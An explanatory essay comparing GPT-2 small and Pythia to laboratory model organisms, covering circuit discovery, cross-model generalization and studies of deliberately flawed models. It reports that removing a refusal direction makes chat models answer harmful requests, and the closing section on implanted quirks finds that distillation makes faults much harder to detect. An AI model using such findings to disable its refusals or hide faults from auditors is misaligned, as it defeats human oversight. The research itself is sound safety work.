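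Claims about one part of a mechanism usually hold in more species than claims about the whole body. Yeast has no blood and makes a different sterol from humans, yet in 2013 researchers used it to study how four statins affect cells. The relevant pathway is largely the same in both species, and the team put the human enzyme into one of its yeast strains. The drugs made cells increase the activity of many other genes, and experiments on human cells supported this finding. Researchers cannot learn from yeast whether a statin prevents heart attacks. To establish that, they must also rule out other mechanisms in humans that cancel or reverse the effect, and the TGN1412 trial showed how easily they can overlook one.

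How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization supported giving patients unregistered treatments based on animal studies, because so many would die without them. A trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo later compared four treatments that had all protected monkeys. About a third of patients died on two of the treatments, and about half died on the other two.

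## How GPT-2 small and Pythia became standard subjects in interpretability

Computer scientists compared one of their own research subjects to the fruit fly decades before they had large language models. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify the expensive computer time he was spending on correspondence chess, and he did so by calling chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) uses Kohler's history of the fly to examine how the choice of chess affected AI research.

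### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. He liked the game because it had exact rules and a clear goal, and was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Many people also took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Go had equally exact rules, but chess had a notation that suited computers, a large stock of recorded games, numerical ratings for players and regular tournaments.

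Most chess programs came to rely on the minimax algorithm. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several turns. It then scores each final position, with high numbers good for White, and works backward from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach positions worth +3 or −2, and after the second, +1 or 0. Black would choose the lower number each time, so the first move is worth −2 and the second is worth 0, and White should play the second.

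Programmers could write a minimax program easily and improve it just by running it on a faster computer. Shannon had preferred programs that looked only at the most promising moves, as people do, but researchers almost completely abandoned that approach after a minimax program won the first big computer championships in the early 1970s. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead, so researchers learned little from the victory about how people think. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists had bred flies for racing since 1910, when "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

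Ensmenger blames minimax more than chess itself. He thinks tournaments rewarded one narrow method and drew researchers away from ideas with wider uses. In his view, fly genetics also stagnated once mapping became routine, but it recovered when geneticists turned to wild flies, and computer chess had no similar recovery. Nobody can test what AI would have gained from another game. Some researchers hoped Go would force them to find new methods, because it has too many possible moves for minimax. In 2016, a program that combined neural networks with a search through possible moves beat one of the world's best Go players.

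Chess, unlike a model organism, was a task, and researchers competed to build programs that played it better. Interpretability researchers try to explain GPT-2 small, a finished model, rather than improve it. They are therefore less likely to let competition over performance displace understanding, but they can still come to favor methods that work only on the model they chose.

### Weights, heads and circuits

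A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates these estimates using a long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights. A computer then runs the model on real text, compares its predictions with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After billions of tokens, the model can continue most sentences sensibly, but its developers can't tell how it does this just by looking at the weights.

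The random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the starting weights. Developers who change only the seed get a different model, much as two inbred mouse lines from the same parents can turn out differently. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Researchers can restart from it, as they can from one of Lenski's frozen samples of *E. coli*.

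Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that represents what it has computed there so far, and each layer adds to this list. Layers contain two main kinds of parts:

- Attention heads move information between tokens. A head working at one token divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information mostly from those that get the largest shares.
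- MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at one token without looking at the others.

At the last token, the model converts its list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

A circuit is a subset of these parts that together carry out one task. Researchers find circuits much as geneticists find the genes behind a trait, by disabling parts and seeing what changes. They have advantages over geneticists because they can read every number in the model, undo any change and repeat a run as often as they like. Everyone who downloads the weights also gets the same model, so it doesn't drift as mouse strains do.

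### An old model and a purpose-built family

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Some papers give the smallest size as 117 million, an early figure that OpenAI later corrected. This smallest model, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Anyone can download it and run it on an ordinary computer to study how it performs a task. But OpenAI released only the finished weights, without the training text or any earlier checkpoints, so researchers can't use it to study how the model learned the task.

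EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, designed Pythia to study how language models learn. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The group trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates, making sixteen models. Within each set of eight, every model read the same text in the same order. The group saved 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training, ten during the first 512 steps and one after every 1,000 steps. None of the earlier public model families they compared had more than 30 checkpoints per model. They also released a tool that shows exactly what text a model read at each step.

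Like Bridges with his flies, Biderman and colleagues put uniformity ahead of other qualities. For example, they trained every model on the same amount of text between weight updates. Many researchers thought this amount was too large for small models, but it caused no trouble.

This design lets researchers compare model sizes or stages of training on the same text, or change only the text. Biderman and colleagues restarted four of the models from a checkpoint 7 percent before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finished the training again. The retrained models made fewer stereotyped choices in a test that matched pronouns with occupations. The researchers could attribute this to the pronouns with some confidence, as geneticists do when two mice differ in only one gene.

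### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small supplies the missing name at the end of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wrote 15 templates for such sentences and filled them with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher score, or logit, than the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples. The gap averaged 3.56. Because logits are logarithmic, a gap of this size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

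A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and choosing the one that is left. The researchers found that GPT-2 small does something similar:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads look back at the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") pick up this record and use it to turn the next group of heads away from "John".
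3. Name mover heads, also working at "to", look back at the names. Because the S-inhibition heads have turned them away from "John", they look mostly at "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" is repeated and record where it first appeared |
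| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

Researchers already knew about induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Aunt" was followed by "Sally" earlier in a text, these heads make "Sally" more likely the next time "Aunt" appears. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find them marking the position of a repeated name here instead. Nobody is sure why some heads lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

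They found the circuit by working backward from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output with what that head produces when the sentence contains three unrelated names. They let this change affect the final scores directly but not through other heads. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head was helping to produce the answer. The three name movers stood out. The researchers then checked what these heads would output if they attended only to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Next they looked for heads that influenced the name movers, found the S-inhibition heads, and then went back another step.

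### How well the circuit passed its tests

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and keeps the rest. They did not set the outputs to zero because later parts of the model may rely on their usual level. The circuit alone produced 87 percent of the original gap between the names.

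When the researchers disabled all three name mover heads inside the circuit, the gap fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. Someone who had tested only the name movers this way could have concluded that they hardly mattered. Geneticists face the same difficulty with the duplicated genes of the frog *Xenopus laevis*.

A circuit can therefore perform well and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues checked for this by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model. If the circuit is complete, this should affect both about equally. The effects were similar when the researchers chose heads at random or disabled one type at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads that made the two results differ by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap. They also found a simpler circuit, without the backup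 and negative heads, that came closer to the full model's performance than their main circuit did. The simpler circuit matched the full model less well when they disabled heads at random or by type, so if they had judged by performance alone, they would have chosen the less complete explanation.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. The researchers did not try to explain them, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are turned off.

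The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent before. An extra sentence about John had no such effect, so the added length did not cause the change. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They justify so much work on one task in one model by comparing it to research on model organisms, which has led to discoveries that hold beyond a single species.

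### A known answer for testing new methods

Researchers could now check new methods against the known circuit in GPT-2 small, much as fly geneticists used the known mutations in Bridges's mapping stocks to locate new ones. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, and his colleagues published a method that searches for circuits automatically. They tested it on circuits that people had found by hand, including the "greater than" circuit, which the model uses to predict that a war that began in 1732 ended in a later year. In that test, the method kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already identified all 68.

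The interpretability company Goodfire later used the same task to test cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with a larger set of parts that are easier to interpret because few are active at once. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the task suited this test because its circuit was well understood and relied heavily on MLPs. Failure to find a known circuit gives researchers reason to doubt a new method, but success shows only that the method works on a circuit that older methods could also find.

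Researchers also continue to study the name task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for internal signs that GPT-2 small is about to answer incorrectly. The task suits this purpose because the answer is a single token, the sentences are easy to vary and earlier findings are available for comparison. The study reports that the model gets 79.7 percent of the sentences right, compared with the 99.3 percent that Wang and colleagues found. Wang's group counted an answer as correct if the right name scored higher than the other name, even if a third word scored highest. Different scoring or different sentences could explain the gap, so two groups that use the same model and task may still be measuring different things.

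The circuit is now so well known that it has become a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main types of heads but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. If such a system "finds" the circuit, researchers need a way to tell whether it ran the experiments well or remembered the answer.

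### What Pythia's checkpoints showed

Researchers knew that language models answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms are common in their training text, but they did not know when during training this connection appears. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia models arithmetic problems and trivia questions at a series of checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they counted how often a number, or the people and things in a question, had appeared in the text the model had been trained on by then. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy began to be higher for more frequent terms only after about 65,000 steps, 45 percent of the way through training. In smaller models, the connection was mostly absent.

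This experiment required copies of the model from the middle of training and a record of what it had read by then, and neither is available for GPT-2. The comparison between sizes is weaker than it looks because the small models got so few answers right that a connection with frequency could hardly have shown up. The group also trained each size from only one seed on each version of the Pile, so the change might come earlier or later in another run.

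### Tools that made both models cheap to use

Most software for language models is designed to train or run them, but TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda started, is designed for studying their internal workings. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), researchers can use it to record, change or replace the activity of a model's parts while the model runs. Wang and colleagues published their code in an early version of the library, then called EasyTransformer.

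The library covers both GPT-2 and Pythia, so researchers can run much the same experiment on either. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used the library to repeat an earlier study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B and extend it to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Sharing a model does not standardize the rest of the experiment, however, and the replication still required reorganizing the original code because many of the scripts did not work properly without large changes.

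Researchers also share dictionaries of features. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. To get around this, researchers train sparse autoencoders, which describe the model's activity in terms of thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Training these takes skill and computing time, and the ready-made sets that researchers released for GPT-2 small in 2024 saved others this work. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can look up a feature and read the passages that activate it, much as a geneticist looks up a gene in FlyBase.

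Beginners also have teaching material. Nanda wrote *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to explain in one place the jargon that had been scattered across many papers. The *Model Selection Guide*, which is undated and hosted on a personal website, recommends GPT-2 small to beginners because it is fast and appears in many tutorials, and to people who work on sparse autoencoders because trained ones are available to download. It recommends Pythia for its checkpoints and its consistent design across sizes. This is only one person's advice, but most of its reasons are similar to those a biologist would consider when choosing between a fly and a cricket.

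Small models are also cheaper to study. Pythia 160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, so disabling each head once takes 144 runs. Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the same experiment takes 1,024 runs. Each of those runs requires roughly 76 times as much computation, which makes the total more than 500 times as large. Approximations can reduce this, but a student with a laptop will probably still choose the small model.

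### How the two models measure up

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what the *Drosophila melanogaster* of their field should be and report that researchers have not agreed on one. They list several qualities an ideal subject would have, and say that GPT-2 has only some of them. They do not discuss Pythia in this passage, but its published design allows a comparison:

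| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Weights, but not the training text | Weights, code and training text |
| Easy and cheap to use | Yes | Yes, in the smaller sizes |
| Others can repeat the training | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Versions from several random seeds | OpenAI released one | One at first; more for the smaller sizes since 2025 |
| Represents a broad range of systems | Uncertain | Uncertain |

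Oskar van der Wal and colleagues added the extra seeds by training nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models. The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, has become harder to obtain. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group had copies taken offline because the dataset included pirated books.

Pythia meets more of the criteria, yet GPT-2 small remained popular after Pythia appeared, probably largely because of timing. GPT-2 small had been available for four years by then, and Wang and colleagues had published their circuit five months earlier, so anyone who chose GPT-2 small could compare new results with that work. Sharkey and colleagues' list mostly covers a model's properties and how developers released it, but newcomers also care about what others have already done with it, as biologists do when choosing an organism.

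Sharkey and colleagues see risks in relying on such subjects. Researchers might produce findings about small networks that are true but of no practical use, or develop methods that fail on the larger systems whose safety they ultimately want to check. Ensmenger made a similar complaint about minimax, which worked very well in chess but was of limited use elsewhere.

(AI safety researchers also use "model organism" in another sense, for a model that they deliberately train to have a fault such as deceptiveness. Such a model is more like a mouse bred to develop tumors than like a standard fly.)

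### Whether researchers have moved on

Biologists have counted papers on flies and mice for decades, but no similar count is known for the models that interpretability researchers study. Reviews of the field do not always record which models papers use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), for example, classifies papers by the part of the model they examine and the methods they use, but its table has no column for which model each paper studies.

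Individual papers suggest that GPT-2 small now shares its position with newer models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses GPT-2 small and three models from 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 0.5B), but no Pythia model. It describes GPT-2 small as extensively studied, but warns that it may work differently from the others because it is much smaller and less capable.

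Researchers now also have some of the same tools for the newer models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of weights. That year Google released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, so researchers no longer had to choose GPT-2 small to get ready-made features. New work such as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* still uses GPT-2 small, partly because of earlier findings about the circuit.

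Pythia is harder to replace with Llama, Gemma or Qwen, because the developers of those models did not release the training text or a series of checkpoints. The closest alternative is probably OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which comes with both.

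## Whether findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia hold for other language models

Few people now use GPT-2 small or Pythia except for research. Researchers study them hoping their findings will also hold for the much larger models the public uses. So far they have tested this mostly by comparing small models with one another. Comparisons with the newest models are rarer, partly because small models cannot do many of the things that make the newest ones worth studying.

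### What the small models cannot do

GPT-2 small and Pythia learned only to predict the next token in ordinary text. Chatbot developers start the same way, then train the model further on example conversations and ratings of its answers. This post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and work through long problems in writing before answering. GPT-2 small may respond to an instruction with another instruction, because ordinary text contains many lists of instructions. Researchers can't use it to study how a model refuses a request, just as geneticists can't use flies to study how an animal regrows a leg.

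Research on refusal therefore had to start with other models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and his colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single pattern of internal activity that largely controlled refusal. Removing the pattern made the model answer most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Researchers have also studied an unusual selection of the things small models can do. Wang and colleagues complained that most earlier work either explained simple behaviors in small models or described complicated behaviors in larger models "with broad strokes". They wanted to explain in detail something a real language model does, and they chose name completion largely because it is a tidy task with one right answer. Members of the group later called such work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who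 looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They suspected that most of a language model's behavior comes from many weak tendencies spread across many parts, which would be much harder to explain.

This criticism concerns what people can conclude from a list of successes, not whether the name circuit is real. Suppose 5 of every 100 behaviors depend on a neat circuit. Researchers who choose behaviors they expect to explain could publish results on all five and never find out that the other 95 don't depend on one.

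Tests of whether findings transfer to other models have the same bias, because researchers can compare a large model with a small one only on tasks the small one can do. These tasks may also have fewer possible solutions, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, carried out the most thorough comparison of circuits across the Pythia models. They looked for circuits at Pythia's saved checkpoints in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used four tasks:

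- completing a sentence with the right name, as in the GPT-2 small circuit
- choosing a later year for the end of a war (the "greater than" task)
- choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"
- choosing a pronoun that fits a name, such as "he" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"

Testing every connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so the researchers used an approximation that needs a fixed number of runs, whatever the size of the model, to estimate how much each connection matters. They then kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

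Nearly all the models ended up about equally good at the tasks, and beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn them sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the name task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as fast as the 160-million-weight model. The attention heads that the models use for these tasks also appeared at similar times. Induction heads emerged soon after two billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and name movers emerged between two and eight billion tokens.

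Individual attention heads changed function during training. In Pythia 160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Another head helped with tasks like "greater than" by raising the score of the next item in a sequence. It lost this behavior near the end of training, just as a head in another layer took it up, and the model's performance hardly changed.

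Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each step of the name circuit depended on the expected type of head. For example, if disabling everything that could influence the name movers reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 2 points, and disabling only the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.2, the S-inhibition heads would score 60 percent. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, these scores were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the answer. The scores did not shift sharply when heads changed roles. A paper that identifies which head does a job may therefore be wrong about a later checkpoint of the same model, even if its description of the steps still holds.

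The circuits still differed in important details. Pythia 160M did the task without duplicate token heads, which the larger models used. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. The most instructive difference was in the effect of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found heads of the same type in Pythia, but there they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name and so helped the model.

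This is good evidence that findings carry over within Pythia, but weaker evidence about other families, because the Pythia models share a design and were trained on the same text in the same order. Similar onset times could mean only that every model was trained on the same useful examples at the same point. However, earlier researchers had seen induction heads emerge at about two to five billion tokens in models outside the Pythia family. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks might allow a wider range of algorithms, and they did not study post-training. They also did not run the demanding completeness test that had exposed gaps in the GPT-2 small circuit, so their circuits may have similar gaps.

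### Different seeds of the same model

Comparing models that differ only in their random seed is a simpler test. If two such models work differently, there is little reason to expect a finding about one of them to hold for a model with a different design and training text.

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and his colleagues tested whether the same neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, recur in GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. Only 1 to 5 percent had a consistent match, so most neurons in any one model seem to be specific to it. The neurons that did recur usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to one letter of the alphabet. Neurons that researchers can explain may therefore be more likely to recur than the average neuron.

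Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied previous-token heads, which look mainly at the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds of Pythia in each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ran all 36 models on ten short stories. The models are so small that he could do this on a laptop. For each head he calculated the average share of attention that went to the preceding token:

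R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(3,2) is the share of the head's attention that goes from the third token to the second, and n is the number of tokens. A head that always put all its attention on the previous token would score 1.

In every size and seed, strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The attention curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will be highly correlated, so these figures are a little less impressive than they sound, and the shared timing of the rise is better evidence of similarity. Larger models also showed the behavior slightly earlier and more strongly.

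Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where they appear. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the location varied even more between model sizes.

Part of this variation is meaningless, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 7 along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect head 7 to do the same job in two separately trained models. A difference between layers is more significant, because later layers can use what earlier ones have computed.

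Trott measured only where the heads attended, and did not disable any to test whether the model depended on them. He also took few measurements after step 1,000, so he could easily have missed the kind of swap that Tigges and colleagues saw at 30 billion tokens.

### What recurs and what does not

The results so far suggest that researchers can generalize about what a model does more safely than about which part does it:

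| What researchers compared | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for choosing the right name | GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Broadly the same |
| Types of head involved | GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M to 2.8B | Mostly the same, sometimes with a different effect |
| Time at which heads appear | Pythia sizes and seeds | Similar |
| Layer in which a head appears | Pythia sizes and seeds | Varies |
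| Which head does a job | Checkpoints of Pythia 160M | Changes during training |
| Individual neurons | GPT-2 seeds | 1 to 5 percent have a match |

Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction between two hypotheses. Under weak universality, separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms but may represent information differently, whereas under strong universality the representations themselves become similar. They find decent support for the weak version and less for the strong one, for which the evidence comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. They warn that if only the weak version is true, even a complete explanation of one model might not apply to others.

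Even the weak version has exceptions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only after analyzing its internals. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and his colleagues reported that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same problem. If networks can solve modular addition in more than one way, they can probably solve tasks such as writing a computer program in many ways.

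Researchers also know less about the heads than their names suggest. Sharkey and colleagues note that a single head, like a single neuron, often has several unrelated roles. "Name mover" describes what a head does in sentences about Mary and John, and nobody has worked out what the name movers do across ordinary text. Two models could both have name movers and still use those heads quite differently on other text.

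Researchers have less evidence about newer models, and some of it is discouraging. A 2025 replication extended a study of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B to Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts state a false claim, such as that Google developed the iPhone, and then begin the same sentence again, so the model can either repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". The replication confirmed that a few specialized attention heads strongly influence the choice in the two older models, but it found much less specialization in Llama. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia 6.9B, so size can't easily explain the difference. But Meta trained Llama on roughly 50 times as much text and used a different design, and the study could not separate the effects of these two differences.

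The gap in size is also far larger than any these studies have covered. The largest Pythia model in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits has 2.8 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, has 671 billion, about 240 times as many.

### Why one language model might resemble another

Biologists usually expect a result from mice to hold for rats because the two species inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Two language models trained from separate random starting weights have no common ancestor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is one reason to doubt that neural networks can serve as model organisms. Biologists can use shared evolutionary history to judge roughly which species a result might cover and which features it might concern, but researchers have no such guide for networks. Researchers also only partly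 understand how networks work, so it is hard to say what a network represents. The philosopher Hardalupas therefore classes deep neural networks with Krogh organisms such as the squid.

The case for letting one language model stand in for another is stronger than the case for letting a network stand in for a person or an animal, because researchers know much of what the two models have in common. Both are usually transformers, and both were trained to predict the next token on much of the same public text. When they develop the same mechanism, it is probably because the mechanism is useful for the task they share. Biologists call the equivalent process convergent evolution. Squid and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately because such eyes form sharp images.

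The genetic code is good evidence of common descent because it is partly arbitrary. Separately trained language models, by contrast, share useful mechanisms but differ in arbitrary details such as a head's number. Trott therefore suggests looking for mechanisms closely tied to tokens and to the training objective. His main example is induction heads, because text is full of repeated phrases.

Developers often make a new language model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means starting with the parent model's weights and training it further on new examples. In 2024 Nikhil Prakash and his colleagues studied how a Llama model with 7 billion weights tracks which object is in which box. Several models fine-tuned from it did the task better but used largely the same circuit. A finding about a parent model may therefore apply to its descendants. This helps people who study Llama more than people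 who study GPT-2 small, because few models now in wide use descend from GPT-2 small.

A finding in GPT-2 small or Pythia is much more likely to hold for another model if whatever caused it is also present in that model. It is reasonable to expect a mechanism that helps any model predict English text to appear in frontier models, the most capable current systems, because they also learned to predict English text. This reasoning doesn't support inferences about behaviors that come from post-training, because GPT-2 small and Pythia never went through it. Researchers also lack anything like a representative sample of models. As Trott points out, companies and laboratories release models for their own reasons, and nobody chose the available ones to cover the range of possible designs.

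### How language models differ from laboratory animals

Copies of GPT-2 small don't drift apart as mouse strains do, so every experiment on OpenAI's version studies the same individual. A geneticist who worked only on clones of one fly would get very consistent results but might mistake that fly's peculiarities for traits of the species. Würbel's warning about uniform mice applies even more strongly here. Researchers can avoid the problem by training more models from different random seeds, which is affordable for small models but unrealistic for the largest.

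Medical researchers use mice largely because they can't do the same experiments on patients, but a company that holds a frontier model's weights can record or change any part of the model as it runs. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time. They found, for example, that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks candidate rhymes before it starts the second line. They judged that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

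The main argument for using small models even when larger ones can be studied directly is that they take less computing to study. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, the simplified replacements for a model's MLPs, can take thousands of hours of computing on specialized chips for a model with 9 billion weights. They consider this approach unworkable for frontier models. However, many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a single layer can contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer. When a researcher changes something in an early layer, the router in a later layer may pick different experts, so it is hard to tell whether the change affected the answer directly or by switching experts. Researchers can't study this problem in GPT-2 small or Pythia, which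 have only one MLP in each layer.

Small models can still reduce the work of studying larger ones directly. A researcher who has found a mechanism in Pythia knows what to look for in a larger model, and checking for a known mechanism generally takes less work than searching for an unknown one. Researchers can avoid the extrapolator's circle by checking the result in the larger model itself, an option biologists seldom have. Academics without access to the weights of frontier models can run this check only in open models.

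Language models also change quickly, and developers now often replace their leading models within months. Human biology is nearly the same as it was in 1950, so medical researchers can spend decades on the same question. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and his colleagues worried that if networks turned out to have little in common, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

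General findings are more valuable when language models are replaced quickly, because an explanation that fits only one model may be out of date by the time it is published. Some researchers expect automated tools to solve this by analyzing each new model from scratch. Trott replies that people would still need a theory of how models resemble one another to make sense of all the results. That is true for science, but a company deciding whether to release a particular model may be satisfied with a reliable analysis of that model, if the tools ever become good enough to provide one.

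### Models trained to have a flaw

In AI safety, a "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault to test whether a method can find it. As with mice given a disease for research, such tests are useful only if the induced condition is enough like the natural one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical researchers who choose animals to model a disease often care more about matching its symptoms than its causes. For a complex condition like schizophrenia, they may study a single measurable trait, such as poor working memory, rather than reproduce the whole disorder. This is risky if animals with the same symptom differ in the mechanism a treatment is meant to affect.

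Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks. Some believed false facts about baking cakes, some favored Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers started from two open models with about one billion weights each, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and instilled the quirks in seven ways. In six of these they took a finished model and trained it further in one of three ways, each with and without unrelated text mixed in:

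- on sample conversations that displayed the quirk
- on documents, such as news articles, that implied it
- on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed it

For the seventh, they added the quirk to OLMo's original post-training data and repeated that stage of training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. They then tried four methods of detecting each quirk from the models' internal activity. One was an activation oracle, a second language model trained to answer questions about that activity.

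How easily the detection methods found a quirk depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled it. Quirks built into post-training were the hardest or second hardest to find in essentially every comparison, both with activation oracles and with a method that exaggerates the difference between the altered model and the original. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the detection method and the starting model. Shuffling the training examples made little difference, so chance in training probably does not explain the results.

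Quirks became harder still to find when Szablewski and colleagues passed them on to 96 "student" models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in their students. The figure fell to 5.6 percent for students whose teachers had learned from pairs of answers. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces of its unnatural training text that detection methods can pick up. A student is trained only on its teacher's normal responses and may not acquire those traces.

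In eight comparisons, Szablewski and colleagues tested how mixing unrelated text into the training data affected activation oracles' success at detecting quirks. Mixing substantially lowered the success rate in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Earlier researchers had reported that even a little unrelated text reliably made quirks harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method on models built in several ways and reporting how strongly each model displays its quirk.

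The study covers only three quirks, and models with one billion weights are probably too small for sophisticated faults such as deliberately hiding an ability. Its strongest results came from comparing the altered model with the original, but someone inspecting a frontier model for an unknown fault will often have no earlier version without the fault.
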